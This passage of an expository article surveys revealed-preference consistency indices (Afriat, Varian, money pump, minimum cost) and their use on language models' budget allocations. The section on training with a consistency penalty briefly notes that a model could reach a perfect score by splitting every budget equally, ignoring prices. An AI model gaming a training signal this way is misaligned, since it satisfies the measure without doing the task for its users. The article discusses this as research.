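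The rule also determines which purchases are treated as errors. Under the mean, the adjustment falls on period 10, when Alice did something unusual. Under the maximum, it is better to adjust the five odd-numbered periods, even though she followed her usual preference in them. It would therefore be a mistake to read the individual fractions as a list of errors without saying which rule produced them.

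Even the mean distinguishes Alice from Bob only if she departs from her usual preference in at most two even periods. With two departures, she would score 0.08. With three, the adjustments to those periods would total 1.2, more than the 1.0 for adjusting the odd periods instead, so she would score 0.10, the same as Bob with five departures.

Varian's index also has the problem with unstable preferences that Echenique raised against Afriat's. In the four-good example from the previous section, both steps of the only cycle have the ratio 5/12 + θ/6, where a larger θ means that preferences shift further. Lowering either fraction to just below that ratio restores GARP, so the mean adjustment is 7/24 − θ/12. This falls from 0.292 to 0.25 as θ rises from 0 to ½, so the buyer with less stable preferences again gets the better score.

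### Locating the inefficient purchases

Varian liked separate fractions largely because they help show which purchases cause the violations. In *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests* (1990), he complains that a single number gives little information about this, and compares the fractions to the residuals of a regression, which show how well the model fits each data point.

The same paper gives a shortcut for finding them. It starts with every fraction at 1. For each purchase, it then calculates the cost of the cheapest bundle revealed to be at least as good, as a share of what the buyer spent. If that bundle would have cost 90% as much, the value is 0.9. Among the purchases in a cycle that have values below 1, the procedure lowers the fraction for the purchase whose value is closest to 1. It repeats these steps until no violation is left.

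Varian applied this to the choices of 38 long-term patients at the Central Islip State Hospital, who earned tokens for work and spent them on things like cigarettes, milk and admission to a dance. Over seven weeks, the experimenters halved and doubled the prices of different groups of goods. Nine patients violated GARP. Of the 266 choices (38 patients times seven weeks, though the paper prints 256), 14 had a fraction below 1, and five of those were below 0.95. The lowest was 0.81. For the patient who made that choice, four of the seven weeks looked inefficient at the first step, three of them with values of 0.64 or lower. The final fractions were 0.81 in one week, 0.99 in another and 1 in the rest. Most of the apparent inefficiency came from consistent purchases that shared a cycle with an inconsistent one.

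The shortcut doesn't always find the smallest total. On Alice's record, a procedure that always begins with the smallest available cut lowers the odd periods one after another, for a total of 1.0, when a single cut of 0.4 in period 10 would be enough. Alcantud, Matos and Palmero (2009) regularly found fractions strictly better than Varian's in the simulations in *Goodness of fit in optimizing consumer's model*.

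### Scoring a particular utility function

The indices so far allow the buyer any continuous, increasing utility function. In *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, Varian also proposed a score for one particular function. For a given utility function U, money-metric utility m(p, x) is the least money that buys, at prices p, as much utility as bundle x provides. The efficiency of purchase t is m(pₜ, xₜ) divided by what the buyer spent, pₜ·xₜ.

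The tea and coffee buyer spent 10 on 4 units of tea and 2 of coffee when tea cost 2 and coffee cost 1. If U is the square root of tea times coffee, the cheapest bundle with the same utility is 2 units of tea and 4 of coffee, which costs 8, so the efficiency is 0.8. The second week is a mirror image and also scores 0.8. The average shortfall is 0.2, twice the 0.1 that Varian's index gives with the mean, because the index requires lowering only one of the two fractions. Under another utility function, the first purchase is almost perfectly efficient and nearly all the shortfall is in the second week. In general, Varian's index is the smallest total shortfall that any well-behaved utility function can achieve, so the shortfall for a particular formula is at least as large.

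Varian meant this score to replace the usual statistical tests. No consumer maximises a simple formula exactly, so with enough data a significance test will always reject it, and the rejection does not show how much of the budget the errors waste. A consumer can also buy quantities far from those the formula predicts and lose very little utility.

The paper's illustration uses American consumption of durables, non-durables and services from 1947 to 1987. These figures satisfy GARP simply because the economy grew steadily. In most years consumers could have afforded the previous year's bundle, so the comparisons all rank later bundles above earlier ones. Varian then fitted a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each quantity to a fixed power, its weight, and multiplies the results together. The average shortfall was 2.0% with weights taken from average spending shares and 1.9% with weights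 chosen to fit the money-metric score. Weights from a conventional regression, which tries to predict quantities, gave an average shortfall of 5.2%. A Cobb-Douglas function implies that the share of spending on each good never changes. The share spent on services in fact rose a good deal over those forty years, but the best-fitting function still had an average shortfall of only about 2%.

### The difficulty of computing Varian's index

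One way to compute Varian's index, as with Afriat's, is to compare rankings of the purchased bundles. Each ranking fixes the fractions eₜ, and the best ranking is the one with the smallest total adjustment. But an experiment with 22 purchases has about 10²¹ rankings, which is too many to go through. Afriat's index has only one fraction, so a binary search can find it without going through the rankings.

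No such method is available for Varian's index. Cherchye and colleagues prove that computing it is NP-hard for every fixed power ρ, so a fast method for all cases would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have none so far. The proof starts from one of these problems, which is to find the largest set of points in a network such that no line joins any two of them.

A shopping record can represent the network if each point has its own good and its own purchase, in which the buyer takes one unit of that good at a price of 1. In that purchase, another point's good has a price close to zero if a line joins the two points, and a price of 2 otherwise. Two joined purchases then contradict each other and can be reconciled only by cutting one of their fractions almost to zero. Purchases that aren't joined don't conflict. The smallest adjustment therefore leaves intact the largest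 possible set of purchases, no two of which are joined, so anyone who can compute Varian's index can also solve the network problem.

(The Houtman-Maks index, the largest share of choices that one ordering can explain, is harder still. Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, no fast method can even guarantee an answer within a constant factor of the right one.)

But these results describe the worst case, and laboratory records are short. Demuynck and Rehbeck's *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming* turns the search into a mixed integer linear program, a standard type of problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. One way is to give every pair of bundles a yes-or-no variable for which of them ranks higher, and to limit eₜ wherever xₜ ranks lower. Commercial solvers can discard huge numbers of rankings without examining each one. On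 experimental data from earlier studies, every measure took less than three seconds to compute. For records of a few dozen budgets, computational difficulty is no longer a good reason to report only Afriat's index.

### The money pump and minimum cost indices

Two other indices express violations directly in money. One is the money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed in 2011. It is based on a hypothetical trader who knows the buyer's habits, buys each bundle in the cycle when it is cheap and sells it to the buyer when it is expensive. The cost of the cycle is the trader's profit divided by what the buyer spends over the cycle.

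In Echenique's example, a buyer takes (0.4, 0.8) at prices (0.5, 1) and (1, 0) at prices (1, 0.5), spending 1 each time. The trader buys (1, 0) for 0.5 at the first prices and (0.4, 0.8) for 0.8 at the second, and sells each for 1. The profit is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 on spending of 2, so the index is 0.35, the same 35% that came up in the dispute over what counts as waste.

Dean and Martin's minimum cost index is based on deleting comparisons instead. If the buyer took xₜ when xₛ would have cost less, the cost of deleting that comparison is the difference, pₜ·(xₜ − xₛ). The index is the lowest total cost of deletions that leaves no cycle, divided by total spending. In the example, deleting either comparison removes the cycle. The cost is 0.5 for the comparison from the first purchase and 0.2 for the one from the second, so the index is 0.2/2 = 0.10. Varian's index with the mean is also 0.10 here,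 while Afriat's is 0.8.

The measures give different results on longer records. For Alice and Bob, the trader gains 0.2 + 0.4 on spending of 2 from each conflicting pair of periods, so the money pump cost is 0.30 for each pair. Researchers usually average over the cycles, which gives Alice and Bob the same score of 0.30 even though Alice has five conflicting pairs and Bob has twenty-five.

The minimum cost index does register the difference between Alice and Bob, perhaps too strongly. Deleting one comparison worth 0.2 for each conflicting pair costs 1.0 for Alice and 5.0 for Bob, which gives scores of 0.10 and 0.50 after dividing by the 10 that each spent. If Bob carried on in the same way for twenty periods, he would have a hundred conflicting pairs and a score of 1.0. His score keeps getting worse, even though his behaviour hasn't changed, because the number of pairs grows with the square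 of the number of periods while spending grows only in proportion. Varian's mean adjustment for Bob stays at 0.10 however long he continues. Minimum cost scores are therefore best compared between records of equal length.

Both indices are hard to compute in general. *Note on goodness-of-fit measures for the revealed preference test* (Shiozawa, 2015) proves that computing the minimum cost index is NP-hard. It shows that a method for computing the index could also solve a classic NP-hard problem, finding the fewest arrows to delete from a network so that no loop remains. It notes that earlier work had proved the money pump index NP-hard too. Researchers often avoid this difficulty by averaging the money pump cost only over cycles of two purchases.

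### Why no index is both continuous and accurate

Afriat's index can give a perfect score to a buyer who violates GARP. Lanier and Quah prove in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* that avoiding this flaw involves a tradeoff, because no index can be both accurate and continuous. An index is accurate if it gives a perfect score exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits the purchases, and continuous if tiny changes in prices or quantities never make the score jump.

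The proof slightly changes the example from the previous section, in which a buyer takes (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. It replaces (4, 4) with the bundle (4 − 1/(3n), 4 + 2/(3n)), which also costs 12, for some whole number n. The buyer still strictly prefers this bundle to (2, 5). But at prices (1, 2) it costs 12 + 1/n, slightly more than the buyer spent, so there is no preference in the opposite direction and GARP holds.

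As n grows, the bundle moves along its budget line towards (4, 4), and GARP holds at every step. At (4, 4) the tie returns and GARP fails. An accurate index must give a perfect score at every step and a worse one at (4, 4), so it can't be continuous. Prices stay fixed throughout, so this conflict remains even if we require continuity only in the quantities.

Afriat's index, Varian's index and the swaps index satisfy continuity but not accuracy. On budget data, the swaps index measures how much of the budget set ranks above the chosen bundle. The Houtman-Maks index satisfies accuracy but not continuity, since in the example it counts both purchases as consistent for every n, however large, but only one of them at (4, 4).

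Losing accuracy seems less serious than losing continuity. Lanier and Quah show that whenever one of these continuous indices gives a perfect score to a record that violates GARP, an arbitrarily small movement of the bundles along their budget lines would remove the violation. With a discontinuous index, rounding a quantity in the second decimal place could change a buyer's score from 100% to 50%.

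The conflict between accuracy and continuity also depends on allowing every well-behaved utility function. It disappears if a researcher is willing to assume certain narrower classes, such as homothetic functions, under which a buyer whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything.

A related problem arises when purchases that violate GARP are used to infer what the buyer likes. No well-behaved utility function attains the minimum of Varian's index for these purchases, because for each function another fits slightly better. Lanier and Quah suggest drawing conclusions from robust preferences instead. One bundle is robustly preferred to another if, for some level of fit, every function that fits at least that well ranks the first bundle at least as high as the second. They show that these comparisons are transitive and that a computer can find them for both Afriat's and Varian's indices.

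### How far the indices agree in practice

The best evidence on how much the choice between the many available measures matters comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* They had 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases for each of 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Each customer also made 22 choices in an experiment, each time dividing 100 tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out.

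The study computed Afriat's index, the Houtman-Maks index, the money pump index and the minimum cost index for each person in both settings, but not Varian's. Within each setting, it then checked how similarly the indices ranked people, using rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings:

| Pair of indices | Experiment | Supermarket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Afriat and minimum cost | 0.988 | 0.905 |
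| Afriat and money pump | 0.944 | 0.890 |
| Money pump and minimum cost | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Houtman-Maks and minimum cost | 0.784 | 0.790 |
| Afriat and Houtman-Maks | 0.756 | 0.698 |
| Houtman-Maks and money pump | 0.644 | 0.582 |

The average is 0.809. The three indices based on money agree closely with one another, and less closely with the Houtman-Maks index, which counts choices regardless of how much each mistake cost. Some of the agreement is automatic, because people with no violations get a perfect score on every index. They made up 28.2% of the participants in the experiment and 15.5% in the supermarket. The correlations would probably be lower among those who violated GARP.

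The design also leaves less room for the indices to differ than Alice and Bob's record does. Everyone faced the same 22 budgets, so differences in record length could not distort the minimum cost index. In that setting, it is fair to say that the choice among the money-based indices hardly matters for ranking people. That may not hold for records of different lengths, or for choosers who make the same mistake many times.

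*Computing and comparing measures of rationality* reports simulations in which a measure that combined the size and number of violations performed better than the alternatives. This fits the Alice and Bob example, in which Afriat's index and the average money pump cost are the same for both buyers because neither depends on the number of conflicts. Echenique recommends reporting several indices side by side.

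In the supermarket study, changing the index made far less difference than changing the setting. The average Afriat score was almost the same in the experiment (0.941) and the supermarket (0.946), but the correlation between people's scores in the two settings was close to zero on all four indices. In a second experiment with 302 other customers, the researchers compared three budget tasks in the same session. Afriat scores for dividing money between risky accounts had a correlation of 0.412 with scores for sharing money with a stranger, and 0.305 with scores for choosing between ham and tomatoes.

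## Language models given prices and a budget

A prompt can supply everything that Afriat's index needs: goods, prices and an income. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, 100 points to divide between two goods. A run consisted of 25 such choices at random prices and produced one score. There were 100 runs for each of four kinds of goods, and people from a representative American sample did the same tasks:

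| Domain | The two goods | GPT-3.5 runs without a GARP violation | GPT-3.5 average score | Human average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | two securities, only one of which pays out | 95 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Time | money today, money in a month | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Social | money for the chooser, money for a stranger | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 |
| Food | meat, tomatoes | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 |

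Random choices would not produce scores like these. When Chen and colleagues simulated choosers who picked random points on the budget lines, 99.9% of them violated GARP. GPT-3.5's scores stayed about the same when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, and when they told it to act as an elderly or a college-educated decision maker.

Rewording the prices lowered GPT-3.5's scores far more. When the prompts gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of the original "1 point = X units", with the same budgets, the average score fell to 0.901 for risk, 0.884 for time, 0.698 for social choices and 0.894 for food. The model also responded much less to prices. Under the original wording, it bought relatively less of a good when the good's price rose, and the correlations between relative price and relative quantity averaged between −0.95 and −0.99.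 Under the new wording, the correlation was close to zero for risk and time. For social choices it was +0.27, so the model tended to buy relatively more of a good when it became more expensive.

Scores also fell, to between 0.780 and 0.908, when the prompt listed 11 points on the budget line and the model had to choose one. Both changes also affected people, but less.

### The same task with newer models

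Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the standard version, each model answered 25 rounds one at a time, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. One variant put all 25 rounds in a single prompt, and another offered 21 options per round, in steps of 5 points. The average scores over 100 runs were:

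| Model | Task | Standard | Single prompt | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
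| Qwen2.5 7B | social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

In comparable experiments with people, average scores ranged from 0.881 to 0.980 for risk and from 0.860 to 0.967 for social choices. Simulated random choosers scored significantly below all four models.

The large models' scores barely change between formats, so these models no longer seem to have the weakness that GPT-3.5 showed with listed options. But the standard format makes consistency easier, because a model's earlier answers stay in the conversation and it can divide the points in round 4 as it did in round 3. Someone who opens a new conversation for every decision may get less consistent choices.

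Part of the fall in measured consistency under multiple choice could come from the test itself, because GARP assumes that the chooser can pick any point on the budget line. If no option on its list has quite the right mix, a consistent model might prefer a bundle from another round that would have cost only 98 points. The test would wrongly count the model's choice as a preference for the listed option over that bundle.

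But this can't explain scores as low as the small models'. Suppose the other bundle would have cost 95 points or less. Rounding the spending on each good up to the next multiple of 5 then gives a total of at most 100, so the list contains an option with at least as much of both goods. A consistent model that prefers more to less therefore can't score below 0.95, and all four of the small models' multiple-choice averages are lower than that. If GPT-3.5's 11 options were evenly spaced, the limit for it is 0.9, and between 32% and 55% of its runs scored below that, depending on the domain.

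### Assigned roles

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports a far larger effect from assigning a model a role. Wen gave OpenAI's o1-mini the role of a biotechnology expert or an economist and set it the same kind of 25-round task. The average score was 0.127 for the biotechnology expert and 0.298 for the economist, compared with 0.916 and 0.850 for two batches of agents without a specialism. Wen suggests that specialists pursue the goals of their field, such as safety, even when this makes their choices less consistent overall.

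This is weak evidence. The unspecialised agents also did badly on GARP itself, with 99 and 70 violations, compared with 88 and 100 for the two specialists. Wen's table gives GPT-3.5 an average of 0.873, but Chen and colleagues reported at least 0.997 on the standard task. The score of 0.127 is also extremely low. It requires that in each of two rounds, the model spent nearly everything on a good that was about eight times cheaper in the other round. Such a score could result from the model sometimes reading the exchange rate the wrong way round, or from an error in the scoring.

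Wang and colleagues gave four models roles that specified occupation, gender, age, education or ethnicity, and found no significant effect on any model's consistency scores. The roles did often change what the models chose in games about sharing, bargaining and risk. This pattern is more believable, since telling a model to act as someone else can change its preferences without making it less consistent.

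### Evidence on models of 2026

The budget experiments above used models released in 2025 or earlier, so evidence on newer models comes from related tasks. In Buchanan and Foster's tests on pairs of investment portfolios, every model satisfied monotonicity, which here means preferring a portfolio that is plainly better. This result is consistent with the high scores in the budget experiments.

*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports a less favorable result, based on 25,920 calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The models often chose the safer of two gambles and then, in a separate session, put a higher value on the riskier one. Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s. A budget test can't detect this kind of inconsistency, because all its questions take the same form.

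*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the results of revealed preference tests on language models as sensitive to the prompt, the model, the version and the domain. This is clearly true of GPT-3.5, but it's harder to tell whether it's true of the large models in the 2025 experiment, because so many of their scores are at or near the maximum.

### Simple rules with perfect scores

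A perfect score doesn't require a model to weigh up the goods at all. Suppose that each point buys 3 units of good A or 1 unit of good B. A model could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | Points on A and B | Utility function that the rule maximises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split the points equally | 50 and 50 | A × B |
| Split the points in proportion to the units each buys | 75 and 25 | √A + √B |
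| Buy equal quantities | 25 and 75 | the smaller of A and B |
| Spend everything on the cheaper good | 100 and 0 | A + B |

Each rule maximises a single utility function, whatever the prices, so a model that follows one of them satisfies GARP across any number of budgets. The second rule in the example buys 225 units of A and 25 of B, which gives a utility of √225 + √25 = 20. Splitting the points equally between A and B would give about 19.3, and spending them all on A would give about 17.3.

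GPT-3.5's choices look a lot like those the second rule would produce. Chen and colleagues fitted a two-parameter utility function to the choices in each domain. The parameters were the weight on the first good and the curvature, which controls how strongly the chooser shifts spending towards whichever good is cheaper. GPT-3.5's weight was between 0.501 and 0.512 in all four domains, and its curvature between 0.466 and 0.520. If both were exactly 0.5, the model would be maximising √A + √B. The human estimates varied much more between domains, with weights from 0.513 to 0.735 and curvatures from 0.330 to 0.981. People weigh meat against tomatoes differently from how they weigh themselves against a stranger. GPT-3.5 seems to have treated all four tasks as the same arithmetic problem, although these averages can't prove it.

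Chen and colleagues considered whether the model's choices might cluster in one place, and they cited the strong response to prices as evidence against this. But that check doesn't exclude the first rule, because a model that puts 50 points on each good whatever the prices will still buy fewer units of a good when its price rises. The correlation between relative price and relative quantity is then exactly −1.

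They also suggest that the reworded prices caused trouble because the model may have fallen back on the midpoint when the wording was unfamiliar, since "50-50 split" is a common phrase in texts about dividing things. This can't be the whole explanation, because always splitting the points equally would have given a perfect score, and so would always buying equal quantities. The low scores mean that the model switched between rules or answered erratically.

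Equal splits are common in other tasks. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave away $50 in all 100 runs of a game where the player divides $100 with a stranger. DeepSeek-V3 always contributed half of its money in a game about funding a shared project. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) found that most models tend to split equally in similar allocation games, but their choices shift when the description hides the social setting.

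Equal splits can get a perfect score when the test is set up wrongly. In a 25-round investment game from *PyGAAMAS*, a French research project at LIRIS, GPT-4.5 scored 1.0 while DeepSeek-R1 scored between 0.15 and 0.83. But the project's description treats the money an asset earns per point as the asset's price, when a higher return makes the asset cheaper. If the code follows the description, a model that always splits the points equally buys the same bundle every time and scores 1. An investor who puts all 100 points on an asset earning $2 per point when the other earns $1, and switches when the returns swap, earns as much as possible but scores 0.5.

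Revealed preference theory defines preferences by choices, regardless of how the chooser arrives at them. By that definition, a model whose rule maximises a utility function has the corresponding preference. But people measure consistency because they want to know what a model will do next, and the model may stop following a rule about the numbers in a prompt when the prompt presents them differently.

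### More goods can make the test easier

Andrews suggests that tests based on GARP may detect inconsistency better in richer settings than two goods and a few dozen budgets, since data from models is cheap to collect. With only two goods, choices cannot form a cycle of three or more rounds in which every pair of rounds is consistent.

But adding goods also makes GARP easier to pass. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) measure difficulty by how large a share of all possible ways to spend the budgets would satisfy GARP, which equals the chance that a random spender passes. They prove that, with a fixed number of budgets, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying and never become too extreme.

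A violation needs a loop of rounds in which each round's budget could also have bought the next round's bundle. Prices can't fall at every step around a loop, so at some step goods are more expensive on average than when the buyer bought the bundle. The bundle is then affordable only if the buyer spent heavily on the few goods that are cheaper at that step. This happens often with two goods but rarely with twenty, because random spending tends to even out across many goods, just as a long series of coin flips rarely comes out mostly heads.

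At realistic prices, most random spenders satisfy GARP when there are enough goods. Crawford and Tian simulated random spenders using the spread of prices in grocery data from Denver. With 10 budgets, more than 90% passed once there were 9 goods. With 20 budgets, reaching that pass rate took 13 goods. Even with 50 budgets, 95% passed when there were 20 goods. Better-chosen prices make random spenders less likely to pass, but 60% still passed at 20 goods in a widely used experimental design with 25 budgets.

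Andrews's hope therefore holds for more budgets but not for more goods alone. Andrews also suggests choosing each budget in response to earlier answers, but this can make the test easier for random spenders to pass. Crawford and Tian tried a design in which each new budget is just large enough to buy the previous bundle. With 10 goods and 20 budgets, 97% of random spenders passed, compared with 77% when prices were random. The design also creates the ties that can allow choices that violate GARP to get a perfect score. Other ways of adapting the budgets might work better, but they would also need to be tested on random spenders.

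Another remedy is to also require separable preferences, under which the goods form groups and the ranking of bundles within one group doesn't depend on purchases in the others. With 24 goods and 10 budgets, 99.96% of random spenders satisfied GARP overall. When Crawford and Tian split the goods into six groups of four and required GARP within each group too, at most 7% passed. However, a model could then fail because the researcher chose the wrong groups. For example, how a model divides money between pasta and rice may reasonably depend on which sauce it has bought.

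Three goods and many budgets seem like a sensible compromise. Economists already test people with three goods, as Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) do in *Ever since Ellsberg*. In an older experiment with three goods and 50 budgets, only 20 of 154 people satisfied GARP, and the average score across all 154 was 0.870. Such a test leaves more room to distinguish models than one where GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both average 1.000. A model that always split its money equally among the three goods would still get a perfect score.

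### Training models to be consistent

Andrews proposes 1 minus Afriat's index both as a score for evaluating models and as a penalty during training. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the score measures how inconsistent the model's allocations are with one another. Each batch of budget problems might cover a different subject, such as groceries, a retirement portfolio or the division of working time. Andrews prefers Afriat's index to the money pump index for this purpose because a small change in a bundle never makes Afriat's index jump.

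Afriat's index has a different problem as a training signal. A single cost ratio determines the index. That ratio depends on prices and income, which the model doesn't choose, and on one bundle that the model passed over. In a batch of 25 allocations, a small improvement to any of the other 24 bundles would usually leave the penalty unchanged. Varian's index could respond to several bundles at once, but it takes longer to compute.

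A model could also bring the penalty to zero without considering its choices, by splitting every budget equally, so training on the penalty alone might teach the model to ignore prices. Andrews intends the penalty to supplement other training signals, which would have to prevent this.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) further object in *GARP-EFM* that the penalty might interfere with training in unexpected ways and that someone has to decide how much weight to give it. They also cite work from 2022 which found that Afriat's index is highly sensitive to how researchers design the measurement.

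Their alternative is to train a model on consistent choices. They simulated 50,000 buyers, each with 50 budgets over three goods. For each budget they drew a random bundle and kept it only if the buyer's record still satisfied GARP. They then trained Chronos-2, Amazon's model for forecasting time series, on these records and had it predict the choices of the 154 people in the three-good experiment. Its prediction error was 31% lower than the original Chronos-2's for the next choice and 17–18% lower over the next 5, 10 or 15 choices.

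That is a substantial gain, especially as most of the people violated GARP. But Chronos-2 is not a language model, and it was forecasting other people's purchases rather than making its own. Some of the improvement may come simply from practice with prices and budgets, since the comparison model had no such training.

### Consistent choices that nobody wants

Andrews's main caveat is that a model can pursue a terrible objective with perfect consistency. The objective can also be wrong for the user without being terrible, as GPT-3.5's social choices show. Chen and colleagues estimated utility functions for the model and for people. When a point is worth the same to both sides, the model's function implies keeping a little over half of the 100 points and giving the rest to a stranger, while the function for people implies keeping about 82. An agent that shared a typical person's money as GPT-3.5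 does would score 0.997 for consistency but give away far more than that person would.

Buchanan and Foster found that models differ enough in their attitudes to risk to rank the same investment portfolios differently. Two clients with identical needs who used different models could therefore end up with different investments, even if both models were perfectly consistent.

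## Why the indices lose their meaning on menus of texts

In the budget experiments, the prompt stated the prices. A company that has a model choose among draft replies to a customer may also want a single number for how consistent the model is, but the drafts have no prices. Afriat's index compares what a buyer spent with what the bundles they passed over would have cost, so the company could compute it only by inventing prices for the drafts.

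### Invented costs

Suppose an analyst has a record of menus and the text chosen from each. On every menu, the analyst gives the chosen text a cost of 1 and each rejected text the same cost c, between 0 and 1. Texts not on the menu get a cost above 1, which makes them unaffordable. At level e, the chosen text is then revealed preferred to the rejected texts on its menu if c ≤ e, and strictly so if c < e.

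If the picks contain a cycle, Afriat's index is c. When e is above c, every step of the cycle is a strict preference, so e-GARP fails. When e is below c, no rejected text counts as affordable, so there are no preferences to form a cycle. The weakest-link formula also gives c, because every cost ratio in every cycle is c. The largest ratio in each cycle is therefore c, and so is the minimum over all cycles.

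For each menu t and each rejected text s, the inequalities from Afriat's theorem require uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(c − e). Adding them around a cycle of three gives 0 ≤ (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)(c − e), which is possible only if e is at most c. The tea and coffee purchases gave 0 ≤ (λ₁ + λ₂)(8 − 10e) in the same way, but the 8 and the 10 came from the shop's prices, whereas here the analyst can set c before seeing any picks.

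Both extreme values of c are easy to defend. Choosing any draft uses up the model's only pick, so perhaps all drafts cost the same and c is 1. Every preference is then weak, GARP holds for any record, and every model gets a perfect score. Or perhaps a draft that nobody sends costs nothing, so c is 0, and a model with even one cycle gets the worst possible score.

Take 50 texts and all 1,225 pairs. One model follows an ordering except for a single cycle of three. Another flips a coin for every pair, which produces about 4,900 cycles of three on average. Their scores are the same:

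| Cost c of a rejected text | Afriat's index, no cycle | Afriat's index, one cycle | Afriat's index, coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All that the score takes from the choices is whether they contain a cycle, and a pass-or-fail test already tells the analyst that.

Varian's index does a little better than Afriat's. When all rejected texts cost c, setting a menu's fraction below c removes every comparison from that menu, and setting it above c removes none. Each menu that needs an adjustment therefore adds 1 − c to the total, so the mean adjustment is (1 − c) times the smallest share of menus that the analyst must discard to remove all cycles. For three pairs that form one cycle, the mean adjustment is (1 − c)/3, which is 0.033 if c is 0.9 and 0.333 if c is 0.

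This does separate the model with one slip from the coin flipper. But the share of discarded menus does all the work, and that share is simply 1 minus the Houtman-Maks index, which needs no costs. The invented cost only rescales it. (The money pump index doesn't even separate the two models if researchers average it over cycles, because each cycle costs 1 − c.)

Pricing each text by its length, and keeping that price on every menu, gives every model a perfect score. Each text in a chain of revealed preferences costs no more than the one before it, so if the chain returns to its start, all its texts must cost the same. A strict preference requires a drop in cost, so the chain can't contain one. A violation of GARP therefore requires relative prices to change between observations, as the price of coffee did. Pricing by length also treats any text longer than the chosen one as unaffordable,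 even though the model could have picked it.

Costs that vary from menu to menu can produce violations, but they then also determine the score. Suppose two models each make one cycle, on different drafts. The analyst gives the rejected drafts costs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 in the first model's cycle and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 in the second's. The models score 0.9 and 0.8. If the analyst then lowers the 0.9 to 0.7, the first model's score drops to 0.7 and the ranking reverses, though neither model's choices have changed.

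Afriat first used cost efficiency to study production, as Polisson and Quah point out. An observer can measure both what a firm spends on inputs and how much it produces. A shopper's spending produces utility, which nobody can measure. Echenique's *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* quotes Afriat making this point. When a language model chooses from a menu of drafts, there is no spending to measure either.

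### Shrinking a menu

Even if the company found believable costs, such as what it pays an employee to check each draft, computing Afriat's index would still require a way to shrink the menu. A shopper's budget shrinks towards the empty basket, and 80% of the budget buys 80% of any bundle the shopper could afford before. A draft reply can't be scaled down this way, because cutting the last fifth of its words might remove the amount of the refund. The empty reply isn't a natural zero either, because most companies would prefer it to an insulting one.

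Interpreting the index as a limit on perception has the same problem. That interpretation relies on scaling up every quantity in a bundle, and a text has no quantities to scale.

How to shrink a budget can be unclear even when money is involved. *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences* (2021) covers choices in which people also choose the wage. The index then has no single definition, because a researcher can either reduce only the wage or shift the whole budget down. Menus of texts can be shrunk in many more ways, since a reply can become shorter, vaguer, ruder or less accurate.

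### Options that come whole

A shopper can usually buy a little more of something with leftover money. Someone choosing between two finished drafts can't. Economists have worked out what this does to GARP for goods sold only in whole units, and Polisson and Quah (2012), in *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space*, give this example:

| Period | Prices | Bundle bought | Spent | Cost of the other period's bundle |
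| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | (5, 2) | (2, 0) | 10 | 9 |

In each period the buyer took the more expensive of the two bundles, so GARP fails and Afriat's index is 0.9. But the buyer may have been indifferent between them. Taking the cheaper bundle would have saved 2 in period 1, when the cheapest unit cost 3, and 1 in period 2, when the cheapest unit cost 2. Neither saving could have bought more of either good, and a strictly increasing utility function fits both choices.

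At other prices, the same two purchases do contradict each other. Suppose prices are (3, 3) in period 1, when the buyer spends 9 on (1, 2), and (6, 2) in period 2, when the buyer spends 12 on (2, 0). In period 2 the buyer could have bought (1, 3), which is better than (1, 2), so choosing (2, 0) shows that the buyer ranks it above (1, 2). But in period 1 the buyer chose (1, 2) when (2, 0) cost only 6. A GARP violation among indivisible goods therefore may or may not be a mistake, depending on which other bundles the buyer could have bought.

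Polisson and Quah still defend GARP for most real shopping. If the buyer can spend the savings on something divisible outside the study, paying more for an equally good bundle is wasteful. They prove that a buyer who maximises utility over everything, including such an outside good, always satisfies GARP. This defence is convincing for groceries, but it relies on the buyer being able to spend the savings elsewhere, and a model that picks the "cheaper" of two drafts has no savings to spend.

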